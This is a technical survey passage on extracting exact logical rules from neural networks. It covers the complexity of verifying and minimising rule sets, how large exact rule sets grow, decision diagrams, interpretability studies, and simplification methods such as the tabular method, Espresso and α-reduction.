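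*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking is co-NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But these results are about the worst case. Checking a rule takes one sum for a single threshold unit and one query for a monotonic network. The competition results also show that many problems on trained networks are manageable.

Thrun's program proved rules about a trained network thirty years before Wurm's paper, and Thrun suggested using it on rules from other sources, such as decision trees. An earlier version of Prophecy, from 2019, also left its rules for a solver to check. Wurm is therefore mistaken when he remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before. His paper does add a precise account of how hard the problem is. Thrun's method doesn't contradict that account, because it can stop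 without an answer.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Co-NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P ≠ NP, which is unproven, and it doesn't determine how slow the best method must be. To get a lower bound on the running time, researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 0.

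Together with Wurm's construction, the hypothesis implies that checking rules also takes exponential time. His network has one input per variable and is not much larger than the 3-SAT puzzle it encodes, so a check whose running time grew more slowly than any exponential in the number of inputs would solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows.

In October 2026 the hypothesis turned out to be false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3-SAT in a time whose exponent grows roughly like n · log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, found by one of the company's internal models. Both results have machine-checked proofs.

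The refutation removes the support for a claim in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025). The simplest exact check of a ReLU network goes through every region of inputs on which the network is a single linear function. With d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, the number of regions can grow like n^(dL), which is about 10²⁰ for five inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Froese and colleagues showed that, under the hypothesis, no method could do essentially better in the worst case. They revised the paper in September 2026, weeks before the refutation. Their proofs that the problems are NP-hard don't use the hypothesis and still stand.

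Fortnow points out that any claim researchers had derived from the hypothesis may still be true, even without that argument for it. Checking rules may still take exponential time, but nobody can now infer this from the hardness of 3-SAT.

The new algorithm does not make checking faster either. A speed-up would require translating rule checks into 3-SAT problems without adding too many variables, and Wurm's construction translates in the opposite direction. Fortnow notes that translating other well-known problems into 3-SAT, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, does add too many variables. The same is probably true of rule checks on networks with numerical weights.

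Even for 3-SAT, the gain is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also doesn't affect how many rules a network needs, because it concerns only running time.

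## Why do exact rule sets become so large?

A rule set can be too long to print even if a program could prove each rule instantly. Sometimes the extraction method makes the rule set longer than necessary, as when NN2Rules produces fragmented rules. For other networks, even the shortest equivalent rule set is enormous because of the rule language, and a faster algorithm can't make it shorter.

### One unit, 184,756 rules

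Take a threshold unit with an even number n of inputs, each +1 or −1, with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 0. With k inputs fixed as true, the smallest possible sum is

k − (n − k) = 2k − n

The unit reaches its threshold and becomes active exactly when at least half of its n inputs are true. Every choice of n/2 inputs therefore gives a minimal sound rule. As Bader and colleagues note, there are "n choose n/2" such choices, which is 252 for ten inputs and 184,756 for twenty.

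An equivalent rule set needs at least 184,756 rules, one for each input on which exactly ten of the twenty conditions are true. A sound rule that covers such an input must mention all ten true conditions. If it left one out, it would also fire when that condition is false, and the sum would then be −2. A rule that requires all ten can't fire on any other input with exactly ten true conditions, so no two of these inputs can share a rule.

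The number of rules depends heavily on the threshold:

| The unit is active when at least … of 20 inputs are true | Minimal sound rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 5 | 15,504 |
| 10 | 184,756 |
| 15 | 15,504 |
| 19 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 |

A single M-of-N rule describes the unit in each row. The middle row is the worst case for any monotonic network with twenty inputs. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that if no set in a collection of subsets of n items contains another, the collection has at most n choose n/2 members. The minimal sound rules for the active output of a monotonic network form such a collection, because a rule that contained another wouldn't be minimal.

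### Functions that change with every input

Networks that aren't monotonic can need even more rules. The standard example is parity, where the output is active when an odd number of inputs are true. Switching any one input changes the output, so a rule that leaves out an input covers cases with different outputs and is unsound. Every sound rule must therefore mention all n inputs, which means it covers only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations are active, so parity needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules of n literals each, and no sound method can produce a smaller set than naive extraction does. That is 512 rules for ten inputs and 524,288 for twenty.

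No function of n true-or-false inputs needs more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. The 2ⁿ input combinations form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs in which the two combinations differ only in the first input. If both combinations in a pair are active, one rule that omits the first input covers them. Otherwise, the pair needs at most one rule.

A network that computes parity can still be small. For twenty inputs, it can have twenty hidden threshold units, where unit hₖ is active if at least k inputs are true. With active units counted as 1 and inactive ones as 0, the output unit adds them up with alternating signs:

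h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … − h₂₀

If three inputs are true, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and if four are true, it is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, these 21 units compute parity exactly, so a very small network can require more than half a million rules.

M-of-N rules don't help with parity if they mean "at least M". Unless such a rule requires all its conditions, it can still fire after one of them changes, even though that change flips the correct output. Ten "exactly M" rules are enough, one for each odd M from 1 to 19.

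A function may also have few rules for one output and many for the other. Suppose twenty inputs form ten pairs, and the output is active if both inputs in at least one pair are true. Ten rules with two literals each describe the active output. The output is inactive when every pair contains a false input, so a rule for the inactive output must name one false input from each pair. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, all of which are necessary. They can be left out of the rule set if "inactive" is the default, but a user who wants a sound reason for an inactive output still needs one of them.

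### The same puzzle in five sizes

The size of a rule set also depends on how the inputs are encoded. In the second MONK's problem, one of the robot puzzles, a robot belongs to the class if exactly two of its six attributes take their first value. Bader and colleagues' fifteen rules for it are the minimum for their encoding, which has one input for each value of each attribute. Three attributes have three values, two have two, and colour has four, so there are 432 possible robots, of which 142 belong to the class.

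The fifteen rules depend on negation. The condition "head shape is not round" takes one literal if "not" is available. Without it, "square" and "octagon" need separate rules. Every rule then specifies a value for all six attributes and covers exactly one robot, so the set grows to 142 rules.

Packing the values into fewer inputs can also lengthen the rules. Suppose each attribute with three or four values gets two bits, and both bits are true for its first value. "First value" then takes two literals. "Not the first value" means that at least one bit is false, and this "or" splits a rule in two. Each additional attribute that splits doubles the number of rules. If the two attributes with their first value are the ones that need only one bit each, the other four all split, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules for this pair. Over all fifteen pairs, the total is 24 + 64 + 16 = 104 rules.

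That total assumes that a false first bit codes the third value of a three-valued attribute, whatever the second bit is. If the third value is instead coded by setting both bits to false, the second bit is true only for the first value. One literal is then enough to express "first value" or "not the first value", so only colour still causes splits, and the number of rules falls to 25.

| Encoding and permitted conditions | Rules | Literals |
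|---|---|---|
| One input per value, no negation | 142 | 852 |
| Two bits, second bit free for a third value | 104 | 736 |
| Two bits, one fixed code for every value | 25 | 155 |
| One input per value, with negation | 15 | 90 |
| "Exactly 2 of 6" rule on the first values | 1 | 6 |

All five rule sets classify the 432 robots identically, so comparing rule counts from two extraction methods means little unless both methods use the same encoding and allow the same conditions.

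### Boxes along a slanted boundary

An exact rule set is finite when the inputs are true-or-false, but it may not be when they are continuous. For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and is active when x + y ≥ 1. With x plotted horizontally and y vertically, the active region is the triangle above the diagonal from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. An ordinary rule covers a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and if the rule is sound, that rectangle can't cross the diagonal.

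The best single rule is "x ≥ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.5", which covers half of the triangular active region. It leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape along the diagonal. Adding one rule for each covers half of the remaining area and leaves four even smaller triangles. With k well-placed rules, the uncovered share is 1/(k + 1), so 99 rules leave 1% of the region uncovered. Halving that share takes about twice as many rules, and no finite number of rules covers the whole region.

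The number of rules grows much faster when there are more inputs. With d inputs the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, so halving the gap takes roughly 2ᵈ⁻¹ times as many rules. For five inputs, as in Thrun's robot arm, that is a factor of sixteen.

Sorting the inputs into bins makes an exact rule set possible again. If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the unit is active when x + y ≥ 9, the smallest exact rule set has ten rules, from "y ≥ 9" through "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 8" to "x ≥ 9". With a hundred values for each input and a threshold of 99, it has a hundred. Coarse bins therefore give short rule sets partly because they lose detail about the sloped boundary.

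### Formulas that nest and count

A richer rule language can shorten the description if it suits the function. In *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020) test each threshold unit for two patterns that have short descriptions. One is the majority function, their name for an "at least M of N" rule. The other is the nested canalyzing function, which can be evaluated one input at a time, in an order where each input has a value that settles the output. Many functions that describe biological processes are nested canalyzing.

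Unit G has it too. With inputs of 0 or 1, G is active when C + 2D + 3E + 5F ≥ 7.5. The procedure starts with the heaviest input:

1. Without F, the other weights add up to only 6, so F is necessary. If F is true, the rest must reach 2.5.
2. E contributes 3, so E alone is enough.
3. Without E, the inputs C and D contribute at most 3. Neither reaches 2.5 alone, so both are necessary.

The result is F ∧ (E ∨ (D ∧ C)), which contains each input once. If at some step the heaviest input is neither necessary nor sufficient, the unit isn't nested canalyzing. This test is fast, but the nested form reduces only the number of literals. Multiplying out a nested canalyzing function of n inputs gives at most n ordinary rules, so these functions don't have huge rule sets to begin with.

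The majority pattern can shrink a rule set far more. A unit fits this pattern if, for some M, its M smallest weights add up to at least the threshold and its M − 1 largest weights add up to less than the threshold. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.8, the rule "2 of 5" replaces ten rules of two literals each.

If a unit fits neither pattern, Liu and colleagues split it into two cases, with the heaviest input true or false, and test the smaller units that remain. In the worst case, the result still grows exponentially. The procedure can also miss a simple description. For example, with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29, a unit is active when at least three of its first six inputs are true, and the seventh input never matters. But the unit fails the majority test because the seventh weight is so small, and the procedure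 returns a nested formula with 34 literals. Splitting on the lightest input as well can produce a shorter formula but takes more computing time.

Training time can affect the size of a rule set as much as the rule language does. On data about 5,644 mushrooms, the procedure produced a four-condition formula for "edible" that was 99.7% accurate. Liu and colleagues had limited each conjunction to three conditions to keep formulas short, but raising the limit to six produced the same formula. After much longer training, the formula had more than twenty literals even with the limit of three. Liu and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the network had begun to fit accidental details of its training data.

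### Diagrams that share their branches

A decision diagram saves space by merging cases that are handled the same way from some point on. It starts at a single node, which tests one input and has one branch for "true" and another for "false". Each branch leads to another node or to a final answer. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), every path tests the inputs in the same order. Each path that ends at "active" is a sound rule, but paths can share nodes.

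Parity shows how much sharing can reduce size. After each input, all that matters is whether the number of true inputs so far is odd or even. Each input after the first therefore needs only two nodes, so twenty inputs need 39 nodes in total. Writing out every path to "active" as a separate rule would again give all 524,288 rules.

Counting works in a similar way. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) gives a diagram for "exactly i of n inputs are true" with at most n(n + 1)/2 decision nodes, because it only has to record the count. For "exactly 10 of 20", that is at most 210 nodes, compared with 184,756 ordinary rules. For the six attributes of the robot puzzle, the limit is 21 nodes, so a diagram offers little advantage over the fifteen rules.

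For a threshold unit with unequal weights, the diagram has to keep track of the weighted sum so far. If the weights are whole numbers, the diagram's size grows at most in proportion to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Equal weights therefore keep diagrams small, although they are the worst case for ordinary rules. Precise weights can make diagrams much larger because they allow many more different sums.

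*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* reports how rounding the weights affected single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy was about 97.8% with weights rounded to one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to build one ran out of memory. Rounding keeps a diagram small, but any guarantee then covers only the rounded neuron.

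For some functions, every OBDD is large. The "hidden weighted bit" function counts the true inputs and outputs the value of the input at that position. If only inputs 2 and 3 are true, the count is two, so the output is the value of input 2, which is true. If only inputs 1 and 3 are true, the count is again two, but input 2 is false, so the output is false. An OBDD for this function grows exponentially with the number of inputs, whatever their order. A threshold network can compute it for twenty inputs with 41 units, if the second hidden layer also receives the inputs directly.

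A sentential decision diagram (SDD) can represent the hidden weighted bit function compactly because it can branch on a whole condition, such as "exactly two inputs are true, and input 2 is one of them". The conditions at a branching point must cover every case without overlapping. Bova gives an SDD for this function whose size grows only like n³, where n is the number of inputs.

No language can describe every function briefly, however. There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions of twenty true-or-false inputs, so most of them take about a million bits to write down in any notation. Networks with a few hundred weights of limited precision can compute only a tiny fraction of these functions, and each network's weights are already a short but unreadable description of the function it computes.

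### Circuits from trained networks

In 2020, *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* also gave sizes for SDDs built from whole networks. Each network had two convolutional layers and one output, and was trained to tell two handwritten digits apart in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers trained the networks with smooth units, then replaced these with threshold units before the conversion. The SDD for a network that told zeros from ones had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. It gives the same answer as the threshold network on all 2²⁵⁶ possible images.

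Networks with the same architecture can have circuits of very different sizes, and the smaller circuit can belong to the worse network. Two networks trained to tell ones from twos differed only in their random starting weights. One was 98.18% accurate and had an SDD of 1,298 nodes, while the other was 96.93% accurate and had an SDD of 203 nodes. The network with the smaller SDD was also much easier to fool. Averaged over all possible images, changing 3.62 pixels was enough to change its answer, compared with 11.77 for the other network.

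A circuit with 5,900 nodes is too large for a person to read in full, but a program can use it to answer questions about the network. For one image of a zero, the shortest sound rule required only three pixels to be white. The network still classified the image as a zero when those three pixels stayed white and the others were changed to look like a one.

Later papers still use diagrams mainly for computation. *BDD4BNN* (2021) uses them for quantitative analysis of binarized networks, and *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) uses them for verification. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) converts a network into an SDD to calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction. In the worst case, the conversion takes time exponential in the treewidth of the network's formula, a measure of how interconnected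 its variables are.

### Is a smaller description easier to read?

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, compared several kinds of model on nine questions, such as how many inputs get a positive answer and whether a given feature ever affects the output. Algorithms can answer all nine efficiently for decision trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer any of them for ordinary "or of ands" rule sets or for Boolean neural networks. Converting a network into rules therefore doesn't by itself make these questions easy to answer, even if each rule is easy to read.

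Positive inputs are easier to count with a decision tree than with a rule set. Every input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so a program can add up the inputs at the positive leaves. Rules can overlap, so adding up the inputs they cover could count some of them more than once. But trees can be very large because their branches never merge. A tree for the parity of twenty binary variables has 1,048,576 leaves.

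Rules with intermediate conclusions can be much shorter than rules that go straight from inputs to output. For parity, "odd so far" can be a conclusion that later rules use. Each input after the first then needs two rules. The count becomes odd if it was even and the input is true, or if it was odd and the input is false. Twenty inputs take 38 rules of two literals each, with "even" as the default. Every rule is simple, but a reader has to follow a chain of nineteen steps to get an answer. The intermediate conclusion has a clear meaning here, unlike many hidden units.

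Experiments suggest that size affects readability but isn't a reliable measure of it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) tested how well people understood logical explanations of decisions in highway driving, emergency triage and a finger-counting game called chopsticks. A formula's size, its use of negation and its subject all affected how well people understood it. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability were poor predictors of understanding. On this evidence, the negations that reduce the robot puzzle from 142 rules to fifteen may also make each rule harder to follow.

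Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators*, compared ordinary "or of ands" formulas with weighted lists, in which each condition earns points and the total has to reach a threshold. People were generally faster with the weighted lists, and those less familiar with logic also found them easier to understand. A weighted list is a threshold unit, so presenting a single small unit as a weighted list may sometimes help a reader more than expanding it into rules. This doesn't extend to a network with many layers of such units.

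Readers don't necessarily prefer short rules either. *On Cognitive Preferences* (2018) reports about 3,000 crowdsourced judgments, which showed no strong preference for simpler rules. But participants judged how plausible a rule was as an explanation, and people can find a rule plausible even if they would struggle to apply it correctly.

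## How can a rule set be simplified without losing the guarantee?

Extraction methods often produce more rules than they need to describe a network. Naive extraction gives unit G five rules where two are enough, and the fixed feature order in NN2Rules can split one rule into thousands of fragments. Editing removes the extra rules, but a careless edit can make a true rule false or leave some inputs without a rule.

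| Edit | Are the rules still sound? | Is the set still complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a subsumed rule | yes | yes |
| Remove any other rule | yes | only if the remaining rules cover its inputs |
| Add a condition to a rule | yes | only if other rules cover the inputs it gives up |
| Remove a condition from a rule | only with a proof | yes |
| Merge two rules that differ only in whether one condition is true or false | yes | yes |

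Removing a condition is the only one of these edits that can make a rule false, because the rule then fires on new inputs.

A subsumed rule is easy to remove because a shorter rule already fires whenever it does. In *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*, Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler show that deleting subsumed rules, rules that contain both a condition and its opposite, and repeated conditions never changes an output. They call a rule set reduced when it contains none of these.

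The proof that a condition is unnecessary can come from the network or from the other rules. A verifier can check the shorter rule against the network, though this has the same difficulties as other proofs about the network. Using the other rules is often easier, since anything that follows logically from sound rules is also sound. If the rule set is equivalent to the network, the rules determine every output, so they are enough to check whether any edit is sound. An incomplete set may not be enough. For example, suppose the only rule is "if D and E and F, then G", but E and F alone are sufficient for G. Proving that D is unnecessary then requires G's weights.

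Deleting a rule that no other single rule subsumes also requires checking whether several others together cover its inputs. This check involves only the rules, but it can be as hard as a proof about a network. Wurm proves, again using a 3-SAT puzzle, that deciding whether a rule set determines the output for every input is co-NP-hard. His rules set the output to 0 whenever the values fail to solve the puzzle. For the clause "p or q or r", for example, the output is 0 if p, q and r are all false. The rules determine the output for every input only if the puzzle has no solution.

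### From five rules to two

The five rules that naive extraction finds for G have these conditions:

1. C ∧ D ∧ E ∧ F
2. ¬C ∧ D ∧ E ∧ F
3. C ∧ ¬D ∧ E ∧ F
4. ¬C ∧ ¬D ∧ E ∧ F
5. C ∧ D ∧ ¬E ∧ F

Rules 1 and 2 differ only in C. Together they cover every input on which D, E and F are true, so the single rule "if D and E and F, then G" can take their place. Other pairs merge in the same way:

| Round | Merged pair | Result |
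|---|---|---|
| 1 | rules 1 and 2 | D ∧ E ∧ F |
| 1 | rules 3 and 4 | ¬D ∧ E ∧ F |
| 1 | rules 1 and 5 | C ∧ D ∧ F |
| 2 | the first two results | E ∧ F |

Rules 1 and 3 also merge, as do rules 2 and 4, but their results only lead to "E and F" again. "E and F" subsumes rules 1 to 4 and every rule merged from two of them, and "C and D and F" subsumes rule 5. Deleting the subsumed rules leaves the two rules that Bader and colleagues found by searching over the weights.

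We merge rule 1 twice, which is safe because rules may overlap. If we had deleted it after merging it with rule 2, we could not have merged rule 5 with anything. The result would have been "E and F" and "C and D and not E and F", which is exact but has one more literal than necessary.

Lehmann and colleagues fix this with an edit. Suppose C, D and F are true. If E is false, the longer rule makes G active, and if E is true, the shorter rule does. G is active either way, so the longer rule doesn't need "not E". In general, if one rule contains a condition, another contains its opposite, and all the other conditions of the first rule also appear in the second, the second rule can drop the opposite condition. Lehmann and colleagues call the combination of this edit and the basic clean-up "α-reduction".

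### Merging into M-of-N rules

In 1998, Garcez and colleagues built simplification rules into their method to make the extracted rules easier to read. These simplifications include subsumption, merging opposites, and combining a group of ordinary rules into one M-of-N rule.

Merging a group of rules into one "at least m of n" rule is exact only if the group is complete. For the rule "at least 2 of {a, b, c, d, e}", all ten pairs of conditions must guarantee the output. If every pair except d and e does, the merged rule is false when only d and e are true. The nine valid rules can still be reduced to two: "at least 2 of {a, b, c, d}", which covers six pairs, and "e and at least 1 of {a, b, c}", which covers the other three.

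The ordering of inputs makes complete groups easy to recognise. If a monotonic network is active on every input with exactly M of its N conditions true, it is also active when more of them are true, so the rule "at least M of N" is sound. For a unit with twenty equal weights, one such rule replaces 184,756 separate rules.

### The tabular method and Espresso

Engineers have simplified "or of ands" formulas since the 1950s, because a shorter formula needs fewer parts in an electronic circuit. They call the task two-level minimisation because the formula has one level of "and"s and a second level with a single "or" that combines them.

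The best-known exact procedure is the Quine–McCluskey or tabular method. It has two stages:

- The merging stage starts with one rule for each active row of the truth table and merges every possible pair, round after round. It marks each rule that takes part in a merge. The unmarked rules at the end are exactly the minimal sound rules.
- The covering stage selects as few of these rules as possible so that every active row still has at least one.

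The merging stage finds every minimal sound rule. If a sound rule leaves out some input x, then adding either "x" or "not x" to it gives a longer sound rule, and merging these two longer rules produces the original. Each longer rule is either a row of the table or the result of merging still longer rules in the same way.

Mereani and Howe, in *Exact and Approximate Rule Extraction from Neural Networks with Boolean Features*, applied the tabular method to a network that detects cross-site scripting, an attack that inserts malicious code into a web page. The network had ten hidden units and sixteen yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a script contains the word "alert". They ran it on all 65,536 input combinations, and it classed 41,549 as malicious and 23,987 as benign. Minimisation reduced the benign cases to 2,560 rules, and any input that matches none of them is classed as malicious by default.

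The 2,560 rules describe the network exactly, with roughly one rule for every nine benign rows. An auditor can look up the rule behind any benign verdict, but Mereani and Howe doubted that a person could make sense of thousands of rules, even if each is easy to interpret. Another of their networks had 34 inputs. Its truth table would have about 17 billion rows, so they gave up exactness and used sampling.

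Espresso, a widely used program from the 1980s, avoids both the full table and the full list of minimal rules. It repeats three steps:

1. It removes conditions from each rule for as long as the rule stays clear of every inactive input.
2. It deletes rules whose inputs the others already cover.
3. It adds conditions back to some rules where other rules cover the loss, so that the next round can shorten them in a different direction.

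Espresso runs the check that each edit requires, so its result is always equivalent to the original formula. The result is usually short but not always the shortest possible.

A minimiser guarantees only that its output is equivalent to the formula it was given. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, trains a decision tree to imitate each neuron, substitutes the trees' rules into one another, and simplifies the result with the minimiser Espresso. He considers this last step essential because he expects the unsimplified rules to be as hard to understand as the network. But the trees learn from the neurons' values on the training examples, without a proof that their rules are correct, and Espresso preserves any mistakes in those rules.

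Al Iqbal's example would need correcting before any minimiser could help. Its rules "if X is 0, then the class is 0" and "if Y is 0 and Z is 1, then the class is 1" contradict each other when X and Y are 0 and Z is 1. This is probably a slip, because the paths of a single decision tree never overlap.

### Networks with only one smallest rule set

Lehmann and colleagues prove that a monotonic network has exactly one equivalent reduced rule set without "not", and that no equivalent set is smaller, so there is no choice to make in the covering stage.

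To see why, suppose two reduced rule sets without "not", P and Q, are both equivalent to the network. Let A be the set of conditions in any one rule of P.

1. Look at the input on which the conditions in A are true and all others are false. The rule from P fires, so the output is active and some rule in Q must fire too. Since that rule contains no "not", all its conditions must be in A. Call them B.
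2. The same argument in the other direction gives a rule in P whose conditions, A′, are all in B.
3. A′ is then contained in A. Because P is reduced, no rule in it subsumes another, so A′ and A must be the same. B lies between them, so it is the same as well.

Every rule in P is therefore also in Q, and by the same reasoning every rule in Q is in P, so P and Q are the same set. This set is also the smallest, because cleaning up any other equivalent set without "not" only removes parts of it and must end at this one.

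Lehmann and colleagues compare only rule sets without "not", but allowing "not" wouldn't produce a shorter set. If "a and not b" is sound for a monotonic network, the output is active when only a is true. It stays active whatever else becomes true, so "a" is sound by itself.

G is monotonic, so its two rules are the best possible.

A search from the bottom of the ordering extracts this unique set. Lehmann and colleagues note that the search can stop early if the maximum rule length is known. With twenty inputs and at most three conditions per rule, it needs 1,351 queries instead of 1,048,576. If the limit is a guess, the rules are still sound, but the set may be incomplete.

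### Ties and greedy choices

Networks that aren't monotonic need "not" in their rules, and then several smallest sets can exist. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with three inputs, p, q and r. The output is active on five of the eight combinations, and there are four minimal sound rules:

| True inputs | p ∧ r | q ∧ r | ¬p ∧ q | ¬p ∧ ¬r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | covers |
| q | | | covers | covers |
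| p, r | covers | | | |
| q, r | | covers | covers | |
| p, q, r | covers | covers | | |

Two of the rules are required, because only "not p and not r" covers the first row and only "p and r" covers the third. Together they leave one row uncovered, where q and r are true and p is false. Either "q and r" or "not p and q" can cover it, so there are two smallest rule sets, each with three rules.

α-reduction can't even reach them from the full list of four. It compares rules two at a time, and no single rule makes "q and r" redundant. Two others do so together: "not p and q" covers its inputs with p false, and "p and r" covers those with p true.

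The tie matters to anyone who reads rules as reasons. For the input where only q and r are true, one set gives "q and r" as the reason for the output and the other gives "not p and q". Both reasons are correct, but a reader of either set sees only one. Listing all four minimal rules makes the rule set longer but avoids this arbitrary choice, because each network has exactly one complete list of minimal sound rules.

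Programs also take shortcuts in the covering stage. Lehmann and colleagues' greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the minimal rule that covers the most active input combinations not yet covered, and prefers shorter rules if there is a tie. They show how this can go wrong with four inputs, p, q, r and s, and an output that is active on ten combinations and has eight minimal sound rules. The algorithm always begins with "p and r", which covers four combinations. Several rules then tie, each covering two new combinations. Depending on how the ties are broken, the algorithm can produce five rules with fourteen literals or six rules with seventeen.

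| Order | Shorter result | New inputs covered | Longer result | New inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ r | 4 | p ∧ r | 4 |
| 2 | ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s | 2 | ¬p ∧ q ∧ ¬r | 2 |
| 3 | ¬p ∧ q ∧ s | 2 | ¬p ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s | 1 |
| 4 | q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s | 1 | q ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬s | 1 |
| 5 | p ∧ ¬q ∧ s | 1 | p ∧ ¬q ∧ s | 1 |
| 6 | | | ¬p ∧ q ∧ s | 1 |

Both results are equivalent to the network, so the bad choice makes the rule set longer but not incorrect. Starting with the unavoidable rules would have prevented it. Three of the eight rules are unavoidable because each covers an input that no other rule covers: "p and r", "not p and not r and not s", and "p and not q and s". These leave three inputs uncovered. "Not p and q and s" covers two of them and no other rule covers more than one, so the greedy method picks it next and ends with five rules in total.

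This precaution doesn't always help, because there may be no unavoidable rules. For example, an output that is true unless p, q and r all agree has six minimal sound rules. At least two of them cover each active input, so none is unavoidable. The rules "r and not p", "q and not r" and "p and not q" are enough to cover every active input, but so are "p and not r", "r and not q" and "q and not p".

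To be certain of a smallest set, Lehmann and colleagues also wrote a program that tries all selections of minimal rules, smallest first.

### How much the edits saved

Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment used a network trained on invented facts about the Loch Ness monster. The network had one input and one output for each of five properties: being a fairy-tale creature, immortal, an animal, a dragon and a tourist attraction. Naive extraction produced 72 rules with five conditions each. α-reduction cut them to exactly the five rules the training data was based on, each with one condition, such as "if Nessie is a dragon, then she is a tourist attraction".

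The other experiments used two of the robot puzzles and a small dataset on whether a space shuttle should land under manual or automatic control. Their starting rules came from the tables of correct answers instead of a trained network, so these experiments test only the simplification. On the shuttle data, α-reduction cut the rules to 33 literals, while computing all the minimal sound rules cut them to 21.

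| Problem | Possible condition lists | Sound | Minimal and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nessie | 1,215 | 243 | 5 |
| First robot puzzle | 59,049 | 13,689 | 4 |
| Second robot puzzle | 59,049 | 1,775 | 104 |
| Shuttle landing | 6,561 | 1,363 | 5 |

Lehmann and colleagues also generated a thousand random functions for each number of inputs. With ten inputs, as in the robot puzzles' encoding, a random function had 584 minimal sound rules on average. Naive extraction would give an average of 512, so for these functions the merging stage makes the list longer and any savings have to come from the covering stage. The first robot puzzle has only four minimal rules because its answer follows a simple pattern. Simplification therefore works well only if the network has learned something simple.

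On the second robot puzzle, the exhaustive search never finished because there are 2¹⁰⁴ possible selections from the 104 minimal rules. Looking for unavoidable rules would have quickly shown that no search was needed. In this encoding, each of the 104 rules covers a robot description that no other rule covers, so all of them are necessary.

These problems are tiny, and the three researchers stressed that their results were of theoretical interest. They expected very large problems to require approximation, perhaps without a guarantee of correctness.

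### How hard is it to find a smallest set?

How hard it is to minimize the number of rules depends on the program's input. If the input is the full truth table, deciding whether a given number of rules is enough is NP-complete, as William Masek proved in 1979. The merging stage takes time polynomial in the table's size, so the hard part is choosing which rules to keep in the covering stage. For a table with 65,536 rows, greedy selection never keeps more than about twelve times as many rules as necessary.

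Masek's result covers the complexity of finding a smallest rule set from a full table, at least when size means the number of rules. Lehmann and colleagues later described the complexity of finding a smallest set as unknown, although their algorithms start from a full table.

A truth table grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so a program that starts from a rule set has a much shorter description to work with and a harder problem relative to its length. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that deciding whether a rule set can be shortened to a given size without changing its output is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has short evidence but checking that evidence is itself a problem in co-NP. Here the evidence is the shorter rule set, and checking that it is equivalent to the original is co-NP-complete. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems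 are harder than those in NP.

Finding a smallest rule set for a network is at least as hard as finding one for an existing rule set, because any rule set converts easily into a network with one hidden threshold unit per rule. Mostefa Golea showed in a 1996 paper on the complexity of rule extraction that finding a smallest "or of ands" rule set for a trained network is hard in the worst case. Even recognising that the smallest rule set is empty can be hard, because it requires proving that the network is never active. A smallest set may also be too long to write down, as it is for a parity network with many inputs.

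All these results are about finding the smallest rule set, and a program can shrink a set without finding the smallest one. Subsumption, merging and Espresso's three steps each keep the rule set exact, so a program can stop whenever it runs out of time and still have a correct result. The difficulty also doesn't arise for single threshold units, because flipping the inputs with negative weights makes the units monotonic, which leaves only one reduced set to find.

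### Impossible inputs

A smaller domain allows shorter rules, and the tabular method can make use of this. Its merging stage treats impossible inputs as active, which lets more rules merge. Its covering stage then leaves those inputs out, because an input that never occurs doesn't need a rule. The "don't care" entries in TT-rules work the same way.

In the full network that contains G, only four of G's sixteen input combinations can occur, and G is active on two of them. If the rules can give any output for the other twelve, "E and F" simplifies to "E" and "C and D and F" simplifies to "D", which reduces the rule set from five literals to two.

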